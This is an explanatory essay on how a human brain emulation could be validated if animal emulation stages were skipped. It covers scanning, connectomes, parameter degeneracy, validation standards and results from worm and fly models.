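# Validating a human brain emulation without emulating animals first

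## What a brain emulation is and how one would be built

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain closely enough to behave as the brain would, and for the same reasons. The usual proposal is to take a brain after death, photograph it finely enough to show the connections between its cells, and turn the pictures into a running program. People informally call this "uploading". No one has done it for a human or any other animal. After hobbyists used a map of a fruit fly's nervous system to play video games, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, September 2026) pointed out that nobody had uploaded a fly.

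Published plans for emulating a human brain call for emulating small animals' brains first, then mouse brains, so that mistakes show up before the human stage. Whether anyone could skip the animal emulations depends on how an emulation is built and on which mistakes would go unnoticed without them.

### Neurons, synapses and chemical signals

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. A neuron receives input on branching fibres called dendrites, and this input raises or lowers the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre, the axon, to the junctions with other neurons. Most of these junctions are chemical synapses. There the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors,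 which are proteins on the receiving cell. Depending on the receptors, this makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Its response also depends on its ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, and different kinds of neuron have different mixtures of them. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use (plasticity), which is a large part of how brains learn. Neuromodulators, which include dopamine and many small protein fragments called neuropeptides, can spread beyond a single synapse and alter how whole groups of neurons respond, over seconds or hours.

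### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the first detailed technical plan for emulating a brain, a roadmap titled *Whole Brain Emulation*, at Oxford after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's software by imitating its low-level operations. They use "simulation" for mimicking a system's outward results and "emulation" for mimicking the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

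They also gave a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and the input I, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g determines the output from the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that produces the right outputs only because G compensates for a wrong F is not an emulation.

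If a model had to match the original exactly, no model of a chaotic system could pass, because tiny differences in the starting state grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains are partly chaotic, so they suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A model that meets this standard does something the original might have done. This makes checking harder, because a model can diverge from the recorded spikes without being wrong.

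*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the trace that stores it, or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Nobody has run this experiment with a real emulation, but language models are known to invent such details, which shows how a model can do very well on its training data while getting the causes wrong.

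Researchers have not settled which level of description an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions, and most of their workshop's participants expected the right one to lie between level 4 and level 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changeable synapses, level 5 adds ion channels and membrane currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Brain emulation assumes that at some level the finer detail stops mattering, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that it is infeasible if no such level exists. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues treat the choice of necessary details as unresolved, including whether an emulation needs neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons).

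An emulation may also model a generic human brain or one person's. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model with the full range of normal human behaviour and learning from one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to pool data from many individuals (*Building Brains on a Computer*).

### Scanning the tissue

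The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

The thinnest axons can be 50 nanometres across or less, but ordinary light microscopes blur details much smaller than 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can resolve these axons but cannot image large blocks of tissue. Technicians therefore fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section. This process destroys the brain, so any recordings of its neurons' activity must be made while the person is alive. Non-invasive scanners such as MRI leave the brain intact but cannot show single neurons.

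Electron micrographs are greyscale pictures of membranes and synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that they carry very little information about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which types of receptor sit at a synapse, or how ion channels are distributed over a cell. Mineault notes that a modeller can get the number of synapses between two neurons from the scan, but not the current each synapse passes, its delay, or the electrical properties of the two cells. The images also do not show which neuromodulators were acting where in the living brain.

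The last gap is serious even in the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists know better than that of any other animal. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as predicted from the wiring, because neurons were also communicating chemically outside their synapses.

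A newer method, expansion microscopy, recovers part of what is lost. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twentyfold, which makes synapses visible under a light microscope. They can also stain chosen proteins, including receptors, with fluorescent dyes. The method still destroys the brain, and it shows only the molecules that researchers have labeled.

### Translating the scan into a model

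Translation begins with software that lines up the images of the sections, corrects distortions, follows each neuron from image to image and marks the synapses. Its typical errors are splitting one neuron into several pieces or merging several neurons into one, and people have had to find and repair these by hand. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, though PATHFINDER, a recent Google program, cuts the labour by a factor of about eighty. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses.

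The harder half of building an emulation is working out how the mapped neurons and synapses behave. Predicting this from their scanned anatomy and molecules is called structure-to-function inference. Its crudest working form is a fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. As Mineault describes it, every neuron in the model had identical properties. Each one added up its inputs, leaked charge back towards rest, and spiked at a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was w_ij = c × A_ij, where A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i (negative if they inhibit) and c is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team set by trial and error. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the feeding circuit much as it does in real flies.

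That is a lot to get from wiring and one free parameter. But Schons points out that the team had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere. Mineault adds that fly wiring varies little from fly to fly and drives behaviour fairly directly, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the same shortcut would work in human tissue.

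Where recordings of living neurons exist, modellers can improve a model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces them. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues count recording brain activity as a core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and recording a whole mammalian brain will probably remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Modellers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer the function of nearly all the neurons from their structure.

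### Running the model in a simulated body

Computing power is the lesser obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of activity in a model with 86 billion neurons, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real neuron has, so by the definitions above this was a simulation rather than an emulation.

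A running model also needs sensory input and a body to move, because a brain's output changes what it perceives a moment later. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore include a realistic simulated body, and possibly a simulated environment, among the requirements, though they assume that only some parts of the body are needed. The most advanced work is again on flies. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a news story in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a model from the Janelia Research Campus in the United States that links the fly's connectome to a digital body, joining each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those of living flies.

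However, a simulated body can move realistically even when the nervous system driving it is wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body, and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. They call the result biologically meaningless. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the trained network was a G that could produce a fly's gait even though F came from the wrong animal. Activity inside the nervous system that resembles the real animal's, as in the Janelia model, is better evidence than a natural gait, though that model also relies on machine learning.

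### How much of each brain researchers have mapped

The neuron counts below are commonly used round figures. The Allen Institute, a research organisation, gives the same figures for the fly, the mouse and the human. The mouse and human maps are those that Zanichelli and colleagues list as the largest.

| Species | Neurons | Share of the brain mapped | Largest map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all | whole nervous system, with about ten separate datasets |
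| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | brain and nerve cord of a male, over 166,000 neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 0.00007% | about 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 16,000 neurons |

The fly entry is the newest. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the complete map of the male fly that September in *A connectomics milestone*. It has 125 million connections, and they described it as the largest map so far by number of neurons. It contains more neurons than the fly's row suggests because it includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. They wrote that maps of a whole zebrafish brain and part of the mouse brain were on the way, and that mapping a human brain was not yet possible.

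"Mapped" means different things in different rows. Human experts have checked the fly map, but most of the mouse and human reconstructions are uncorrected software output. In the human sample, people had fully proofread only 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The mouse cube has a compensating advantage, which Princeton University (2025) stressed in announcing it. The team recorded the mouse's neurons while showing it short video clips, then cut up the same piece of brain, so modellers have both the wiring and a record of the neurons' activity for that cubic millimetre.

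A human brain has about 1.4 million times the volume of the human sample. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of the whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would occupy at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

### Three versions of the direct route

Schons describes the standard order of work, which is to emulate a brain of under a million neurons, most likely a zebrafish's, then a mouse's, and then a human's. Each whole-animal emulation on that path is called an animal stage. A direct route skips some or all of these stages, and how many it skips matters a great deal.

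The mildest version skips only nonhuman mammals. A team would build and test an emulation of a fly or a larval fish, then move on to the human brain without first trying the method on another mammal's cortex.

A bolder team would not emulate any whole animal but would still use animal tissue. It could practise scanning on mouse brains, record from mouse neurons in a dish, and learn to infer function from structure using samples like the mouse cube, which provide both wiring and activity. But it could not compare a complete running model with a living animal.

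The strictest version excludes all animal data, and it is hard to see how anyone could follow it. Every complete connectome comes from an animal. The standard equations for the spike, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, are based on measurements of squid axons. A team that used none of this data would have to rebuild much of neuroscience from human tissue alone.

From here on, "direct route" by itself means the bolder course, which allows experiments on animal tissue but no emulation of a whole animal.

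## What it takes to show that an emulation is correct

A team that emulated a human brain without first emulating animals could not compare an emulated animal with a living one, so it would need other grounds for believing that its human model was right. Validation means checking a scan, a translation method or a model against independent evidence of the right answer. Sandberg and Bostrom count validation among the supporting technologies that brain emulation needs, and they think neuroscience is behind on it. They say neuroscientists test data much as early programmers debugged code, by repeating the work or by investigating unexpected results. Software projects developed systematic testing as they grew, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect large-scale neuroscience to need it too.

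### Five things to validate

They list five requirements. The scan must show what was in the tissue. The interpretation of the scan must trace the neurons, find the synapses and assign the right parameters to them. The equations that model neurons, synapses and learning must describe how these behave. The software must solve the equations accurately. Finally, the finished emulation needs its own tests.

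The software is the easiest of these to check, because doing so requires no tissue. A program simulates a model brain in small time steps, and a modeller can rerun it with smaller steps to see whether the result changes. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that overly large steps can make model neurons fire in false synchrony, which fades as the steps shrink. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so builders of a very large model will have a reason to use steps that are too large.

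Errors of interpretation are harder to find. Proofreaders' corrections to the reconstructed brain of a fruit fly larva suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that similar omissions in a human emulation could erase or distort memories, which would look like amnesia.

Sandberg and Bostrom want validation built into every step so that bad data do not confuse the later ones. The fly model from the previous section shows how they could. Its connection strengths were synapse counts multiplied by a constant, c, that the team tuned by hand. If the tracing software had missed a fifth of all synapses, evenly across the brain, the team would have settled on a value of c 25 per cent higher. The model would have run exactly as before, so testing it could not have revealed the mistake. If the software had missed more synapses in some regions than in others, no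 single value of c could have made up for it, and the cause of the model's errors would have been hard to trace.

### From a single cell to a particular person

Saying that an emulation is "correct" can mean several things, and some are much harder to establish than others.

The weakest useful claim is that a model neuron behaves like the real one. Experimenters can test this with a patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed onto a cell's membrane, which lets them control the cell's voltage or current and sample its response more than 10,000 times a second. Recordings usually last minutes or hours, and most are made in slices or cell cultures. Modellers commonly fit a model to some of the recordings and test it on the rest (the held-out data). Passing this test is not enough for an emulation. Hardly any neurons in the scanned brain will have been recorded, so the model's parameters will have to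 come from the neurons' anatomy and molecules. The relevant experiment is to record from a cell, scan that same cell, predict its responses from the scan alone, and then compare the prediction with the recording.

The next claim is that an emulated circuit of neurons turns input into output as the real circuit does. Good cell models do not guarantee this, because wiring errors, missing chemical signals or false synchrony can make a network behave wrongly even when each neuron looks right in isolation. To learn how one cell affects another, experimenters stimulate the first and record from the second. For the whole network, Linssen and Koene propose a set of statistics, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons and responses to outside stimuli. They concede that it can be hard to tell what these scores test, since nobody can yet decode the meaning of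 spikes in general, and that nobody knows which scores are good enough.

The choice of circuit also affects how hard validation is. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote brain emulation, said that validation will be tough if researchers choose small pieces of tissue arbitrarily. He suggested using the retina or a very small animal. Sandberg and Bostrom also favour the retina. They point out that many heavily studied parts of the brain, such as columns of cortex, have poorly characterised inputs, outputs and functions, so modellers have little to check an emulation of them against.

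A still stronger claim is that the whole brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest standard for this requires the model to produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or waking. A higher standard requires the full range of human behaviour and learning. The human evidence at this scale is coarse. Electrodes in patients sample very small volumes. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, covers the whole brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that even at a resolution of one cubic millimetre it merges the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and its signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. A model could therefore match these data even if many of its neurons were wrong.

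Psychological tests fill some of the gap. Linssen and Koene list many, including the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and the N-back task, in which they watch a sequence and respond when an item matches the one N steps earlier. Failing these tests would clearly show that a model is defective, but a model that passed might still have reached the right answers through a process different from the brain's.

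The strongest claim is that the emulation is a particular person. By Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion, its activity must be closer to the original brain's than any other brain's activity is. Since the scan destroys the brain, any data the comparison needs from the original must be collected beforehand. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, including weaknesses as well as skills, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic. Their tests include questions about personal memories, and they suggest testing soon after the emulation starts, because becoming an emulation might itself change someone's personality.

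Memory questions are only useful if the builders could not have supplied the answers. A model trained on the person's diary would do well on questions about anything in it. The person would therefore have to write down some memories before death and have someone keep them from the builders, as a kind of held-out data. Animal experiments allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train an animal before scanning it. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

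### Why an exact match cannot be the standard

A test of this kind can't require the model to reproduce the original spike for spike, because the brain is noisy and probably partly chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so even small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour.

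Their softer standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, requires measuring that noise. One way is to present the same stimulus to the same tissue many times and measure how much the responses differ from each other. The model passes if it differs from the recordings by no more than the responses differ from each other.

Koene gives a reason to think the standard is attainable. In his view, the brain devotes considerable resources to making its activity predictable, so that one region can communicate reliably with another. For instance, neurons fire spikes in bursts, and groups of neurons carry the same signal. If so, an emulation, like a digital music recording, does not need unlimited precision.

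However, a model can meet this criterion at every synapse and still fail it for the whole cell, because model errors can add up faster than noise. If a neuron sums N inputs that each fluctuate independently by a typical amount σ, the fluctuations partly cancel and the total varies by about √N × σ. If the model makes the same small error b in every input, nothing cancels and the total is wrong by N × b. With 10,000 inputs, the noise in the total is 100σ and the error is 10,000b, so an error only a hundredth as large as the noise at each synapse becomes as large as the noise in the total. A badly chosen constant, such as the fly model's c, causes this kind of error. A modeller who checked synapses one at a time would find each error far below the noise and pass them all, so the comparison with noise has to be repeated for cells, circuits and the whole brain.

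### Why matching behaviour is not enough

Even if exact spikes are too much to ask, the right behaviour is not enough to show that an emulation is correct, because the worm connectome described earlier made a fly's body walk. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want tests that "move beyond simple activity prediction" and cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, such as exciting or silencing chosen neurons.

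They also separate the question of whether a model is the right kind of thing to be an emulation from the question of how accurate it is. To answer the first question, they introduce the "minimal brain emulation", the minimum requirements a model must meet to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. They grade models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each model neuron, neuromodulation, and time resolution. The wiring scale runs from random or artificial connections to a complete connectome with verified synapses, and the plasticity scale runs from a network that never changes to one that grows and prunes connections. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

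Meeting the minimum structural requirements does not show that a model is accurate. Faithfulness is a separate quantity, measured by how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. A model could include every required component and have the wrong parameter values for all of them. A team that went straight to a human emulation could therefore meet every structural requirement and still know very little about whether the model worked.

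### Many circuits, one rhythm

Comparing the activity inside the model with that of real neurons is a better test than comparing behaviour. But this test can also mislead, because many different parameter settings can produce the same observed activity, a problem neuroscientists call degeneracy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) gave a demonstration that is still very clear, using a circuit that helps control the lobster's stomach. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. The team reduced it to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They took five versions of one neuron, five of another and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, which gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They simulated every pairing of the two sets, which made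 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. The team then applied a much stricter test. They used recordings of 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts. This left 452,516 model circuits, 2.2 per cent of the total, that fell inside the normal range on all 15. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and across them nearly every synapse took every strength the team had tried, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell.

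Tightening the test again did not help much. The team picked three model circuits, with a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and looked for others within 10 per cent of them on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, but most of the synapses in these still varied over the whole range. The data did constrain a few things. One synapse was almost always weak in working circuits, as it is in real lobsters, and the speed of the rhythm depended largely on which version of the pacemaker neuron the circuit contained.

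These are simplified models of a tiny circuit, so the percentages do not carry over to cortex, but the reasoning does. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation needs the right internal rule as well as the right output. Someone who knew only the lobster's rhythm would have hundreds of thousands of candidate models and could not tell which had the right rule.

If lobsters themselves reach the same rhythm with different parameters, as Prinz and colleagues suspect, then any working set will do for an emulation of a generic brain, but not for an emulation of a particular person, which aims to recover that person's own settings. Even for a generic brain, averaging each parameter over many donors could cause problems. Prinz and colleagues infer that the rhythm depends on the correlated values of many parameters, so that a change in one can make up for a change in another. Averaging could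 lose those correlations and produce a combination that no donor had and that does not work. This is a practical worry because the first human emulations will probably pool data from many people.

Later work found the same pattern in models of mammalian circuits. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 working models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories apart. Their synaptic strengths varied widely. In one of four networks with similar activity and performance, a whole class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired.

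A follow-up on the lobster circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, used 100 models with different parameters and similar output. The rhythm survived changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own membrane properties. This makes it harder to rely on electron micrographs, which show synapses clearly but reveal very little about ion channels.

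### What the wiring settles and what it leaves open

Prinz and colleagues let the synapses vary freely. A team with a connectome would know which synapses exist and roughly how large they are, which should rule out many of the candidates.

In the fly's visual system, knowing the wiring and what the circuit is for apparently rules out many incorrect models. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a network built from a connectome, which showed which cells connect, how many synapses join them, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. The strength of a single synapse was unknown, so the modellers trained the network to detect visual motion, adjusting one scaling factor for each pair of connected cell types along with other unknown parameters. The trained network agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies, though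 it had not been fitted to those recordings. The modellers had a complete wiring diagram and a good idea of what the circuit is for, and a team emulating a human brain may lack these advantages.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that networks with the same wiring can often behave differently if the properties of their neurons and synapses differ. As *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises this work, recording a small share of the neurons can be enough to show which of the possible patterns of activity is right. This is encouraging for human emulation, where recording every neuron is infeasible. But it is a theoretical result about model networks, and it does not establish how many neurons someone would have to record in human cortex, whose connectome would contain errors and whose neurons also communicate by chemicals that the wiring does not show.

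Matching recorded activity may not be enough to show that an emulation is correct, because models with different wiring can match it about equally well. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes two sets of models trained to reproduce the firing rates and visual preferences of recorded neurons. One set had synaptic strengths held close to values measured in real tissue, and the other, a set of ten, did not have that constraint. The two sets scored 0.73 and 0.70 for firing rates, and 0.68 and 0.64 for selectivity to the orientation of a visual stimulus. In the constrained models, excitatory neurons in the upper layers connected more strongly to others that preferred the same direction of motion. Without the constraint, that rule disappeared, and connections between neurons with similar preferred orientations became relatively weak.

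### Recordings and perturbations from the same kind of tissue

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that observing a brain is usually not enough to determine a model's parameters. Even with long recordings and a known connectome, many parameter sets fit the data because of feedback loops. For example, if two neurons always fire together, the first may drive the second, or a third may drive both. Observation can't distinguish these cases unless the pattern breaks, but silencing the first neuron can.

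Perturbations work because they push a circuit into states it would not enter by itself, where models that had made the same predictions start to make different ones. Patch clamps can do this for a few cells at a time. Optogenetics can do it for many, by genetically engineering neurons to have light-sensitive channels or pumps, so experimenters can switch the cells on or off with light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, fitting a neuron's responses takes far less data when the data come from perturbations. Drugs may help too. Prinz and colleagues suggested that fewer of their 452,516 lobster circuits might pass if the circuits also had to work properly under various neuromodulators.

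Perturbations are also a demanding test of a finished model. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared a standard artificial network with one that had spiking neurons and separate, realistically connected excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these features improved predictions of how the circuit would respond to perturbations, both in simulated data and in recordings from living mice. So, at least in mouse cortex, internal details that ordinary recordings fail to determine can measurably affect how well a model predicts the effects of an intervention.

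The safest way to check a human emulation is against human neurons that someone has recorded, disturbed and then scanned. Since few such experiments are possible in a living person, most of those neurons will have to come from slices of tissue removed in surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues would instead learn the mapping from structure to function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then apply it to larger brains. That works only if the mapping also holds in those brains. A rule that correctly turns a fly's synapse counts into currents may be wrong for human synapses, and degeneracy means that a wrong rule could still yield plausible activity once modellers had tuned the remaining parameters.

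## What the animal stages are meant to test

The animal stages are one way to test whether a rule learned in one species holds in the next. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into two phases. In the first, researchers work on pieces of tissue, settle how much detail an emulation needs, and build a pipeline that turns a sample into a running model with little human help. The second phase covers whole organisms: a worm, a more complex invertebrate that can learn, a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a human. They expect the main problem by then to be scaling up methods that already work on a small scale.

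### The five organisms

The worm is *C. elegans*, in which every adult has the same fixed number of cells and the same identifiable neurons. Researchers can therefore combine measurements of each neuron from many worms, which they cannot do in a mammal. A worm model can also contain the whole nervous system, so researchers can compare its behaviour, from sensing a chemical to crawling towards it, with a real worm's. With a model of an isolated circuit, they have to invent the signals that would have come from the rest of the brain, and if the model gives wrong results, the fault may lie in those signals.

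Sandberg and Bostrom allow that this stage may be unnecessary, and that the first emulated organism could be a more complex invertebrate. They also give a practical reason for choosing a different animal. Biologists mapped the worm's wiring in 1986 but still lacked detailed electrical recordings in 2008, probably because its neurons are so small. Freshwater snails and fruit flies looked promising instead. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, but no one has completed one in the eighteen years since.

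The next stage adds learning. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. This is a much stricter test than checking for normal fly behaviour, which a model could reproduce from wiring that all flies share. A learned response depends on changes in one animal's brain, which the scan must capture and the translation must interpret correctly.

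A good version of the test would hide the answer from the modellers. Trainers could toss a coin for each fly to decide which of two odours to teach it to avoid, then hand over the brains without revealing how the coins landed. If the scan has lost the memory, each emulation has an even chance of avoiding the right odour by luck. Ten correct results out of ten would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts (1/2¹⁰). Nobody has run this test, because it needs a working emulation.

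The small-mammal stage, in mice or rats, is meant to show that the method can handle mammalian neuroanatomy. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. It is also the first animal in the sequence whose brain is too large to record in full, so modellers would have to infer most of its parameters, as they would for a human.

Sandberg and Bostrom want to use the large-mammal stage to learn more about how well an emulation preserves individuality, memory and skills, and to investigate safety concerns. They cite estimates that a mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human, a cat 3 per cent and a macaque 14 per cent. Going from a macaque to a human would therefore mean a sevenfold increase in scale, compared with a thousandfold increase from a mouse.

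Individuality can be tested earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues report that genetically identical flies have stable quirks, such as a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days, and that genetically identical mice differ persistently in anxiety and sociability. A team could record such quirks before the scan and look for them in the emulation. Safety is harder to test in a smaller animal, because people would be more likely to recognise distress in an emulated monkey than in an emulated fly. The monkey stage is therefore the last opportunity to notice a fault that causes distress before it affects a human emulation.

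Completing every animal stage would lower the risk of the first human emulation but not remove it, because some abilities, including language and talking about one's own past, would appear for the first time in the human.

How much delay the animal stages would cause depends on what is holding the field back. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the gaps between stages from the growth of computing power alone. At the same level of detail, a macaque emulation would become affordable three to five years before a human one, and a mouse emulation 11 to 19 years before. But they warned that if scanning, interpretation or modelling turned out to be the slowest part, enough computing power would already be available when researchers solved the last problem, and progress from simple to complex brains could be rapid. The field now looks more like this second case. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025),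 a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' findings, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. It also budgets $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. On those figures, mapping a mouse first would add about one per cent to the cost of mapping, so skipping it would save time but very little money.

### Learning the rules where everything can be measured

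Zanichelli and colleagues keep the order of the stages but give a more specific reason for it. They plan to learn how to infer function from structure in small animals and then apply this to mammals, so they want data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual animals. Work on small animals should also show which biological details matter, so that researchers don't have to collect the others from a much larger brain. A validated small emulation would also help justify the cost of a mammalian one.

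One proposal for the fly uses data on synapses to reduce the number of neuron pairs that experimenters must test. A fly brain has about 140,000 neurons, so there are roughly 20 billion pairs in which one neuron might affect another. That is too many to test, but only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Pospisil and colleagues suggest that neurons that don't share a synapse are unlikely to have much direct effect on each other. If so, experimenters need to measure only about two million pairs. The assumption is weakest where neurons signal outside their synapses.

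The mouse is harder to measure because light scatters in its brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. For this reason Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse "the critical test case" for inferring function from structure.

Their argument supports emulating a mouse less directly than it supports recording from mouse tissue and then scanning it, which the direct route allows. Emulating a whole mouse would add a check on whether the model sleeps, moves, learns and remembers as the animal did.

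### The worm: complete wiring and poor predictions

The worm experiment mentioned earlier, in which signals often failed to follow the wiring, also tested how well a complete connectome predicts neural responses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared the responses they evoked with the predictions of a model based on anatomy. The details are in the preprint, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*.

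The team recorded from 113 immobilised worms. They took the model's connection strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and stimulated the model's neurons as they had stimulated the real ones. Neurons joined directly by a synapse were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs for which the model predicted a strong response tended to have stronger ones. Over all pairs, though, R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

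Wrong connection strengths might have explained this, so the team fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding any connection that was missing from the connectome. Agreement improved but was still poor. They treated the network as linear and steady during the fitting, which may account for part of the remaining mismatch.

Another part comes from signals that travel outside the synapses. The team repeated the experiment on mutant worms that cannot properly release the contents of dense-core vesicles, the small packets that carry neuropeptides and certain other chemicals. In these worms the responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. Of the 1,314 neuron pairs that the team was confident were functionally connected in normal worms, 53 passed a strict test for having no functional connection in the mutants, and Randi and colleagues consider this a lower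 bound. The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. When the team stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly although the wiring predicted almost no response. In the mutants these responses were smaller or less frequent.

Some of this may apply only to worms. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, and Randi and colleagues note that this may work especially well in an animal as small as *C. elegans*, whereas distance may limit how fast and how far the same signals travel in a larger brain. Most worm neurons also appear to communicate through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes. But neuropeptides and their receptors are present throughout the mouse cortex too, and in any species a complete connectome can still leave out signals that drive activity within seconds.

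Other modellers can now test their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of neurons that control crawling. The modellers stimulated one simulated neuron at a time and mapped the responses to compare them with the atlas.

The worm's other problem is a shortage of recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrical recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels. Contributors to OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, have therefore had to estimate many channel parameters from other species. They have built a model that crawls, but it does not yet reproduce learning or the way a worm follows chemicals and temperature, so researchers could not run the trained-animal test on it.

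### The fly: good predictions for simple reflexes

The fly model with a single tuned constant has done better (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). Shiu, Sterne and colleagues chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent agreed.

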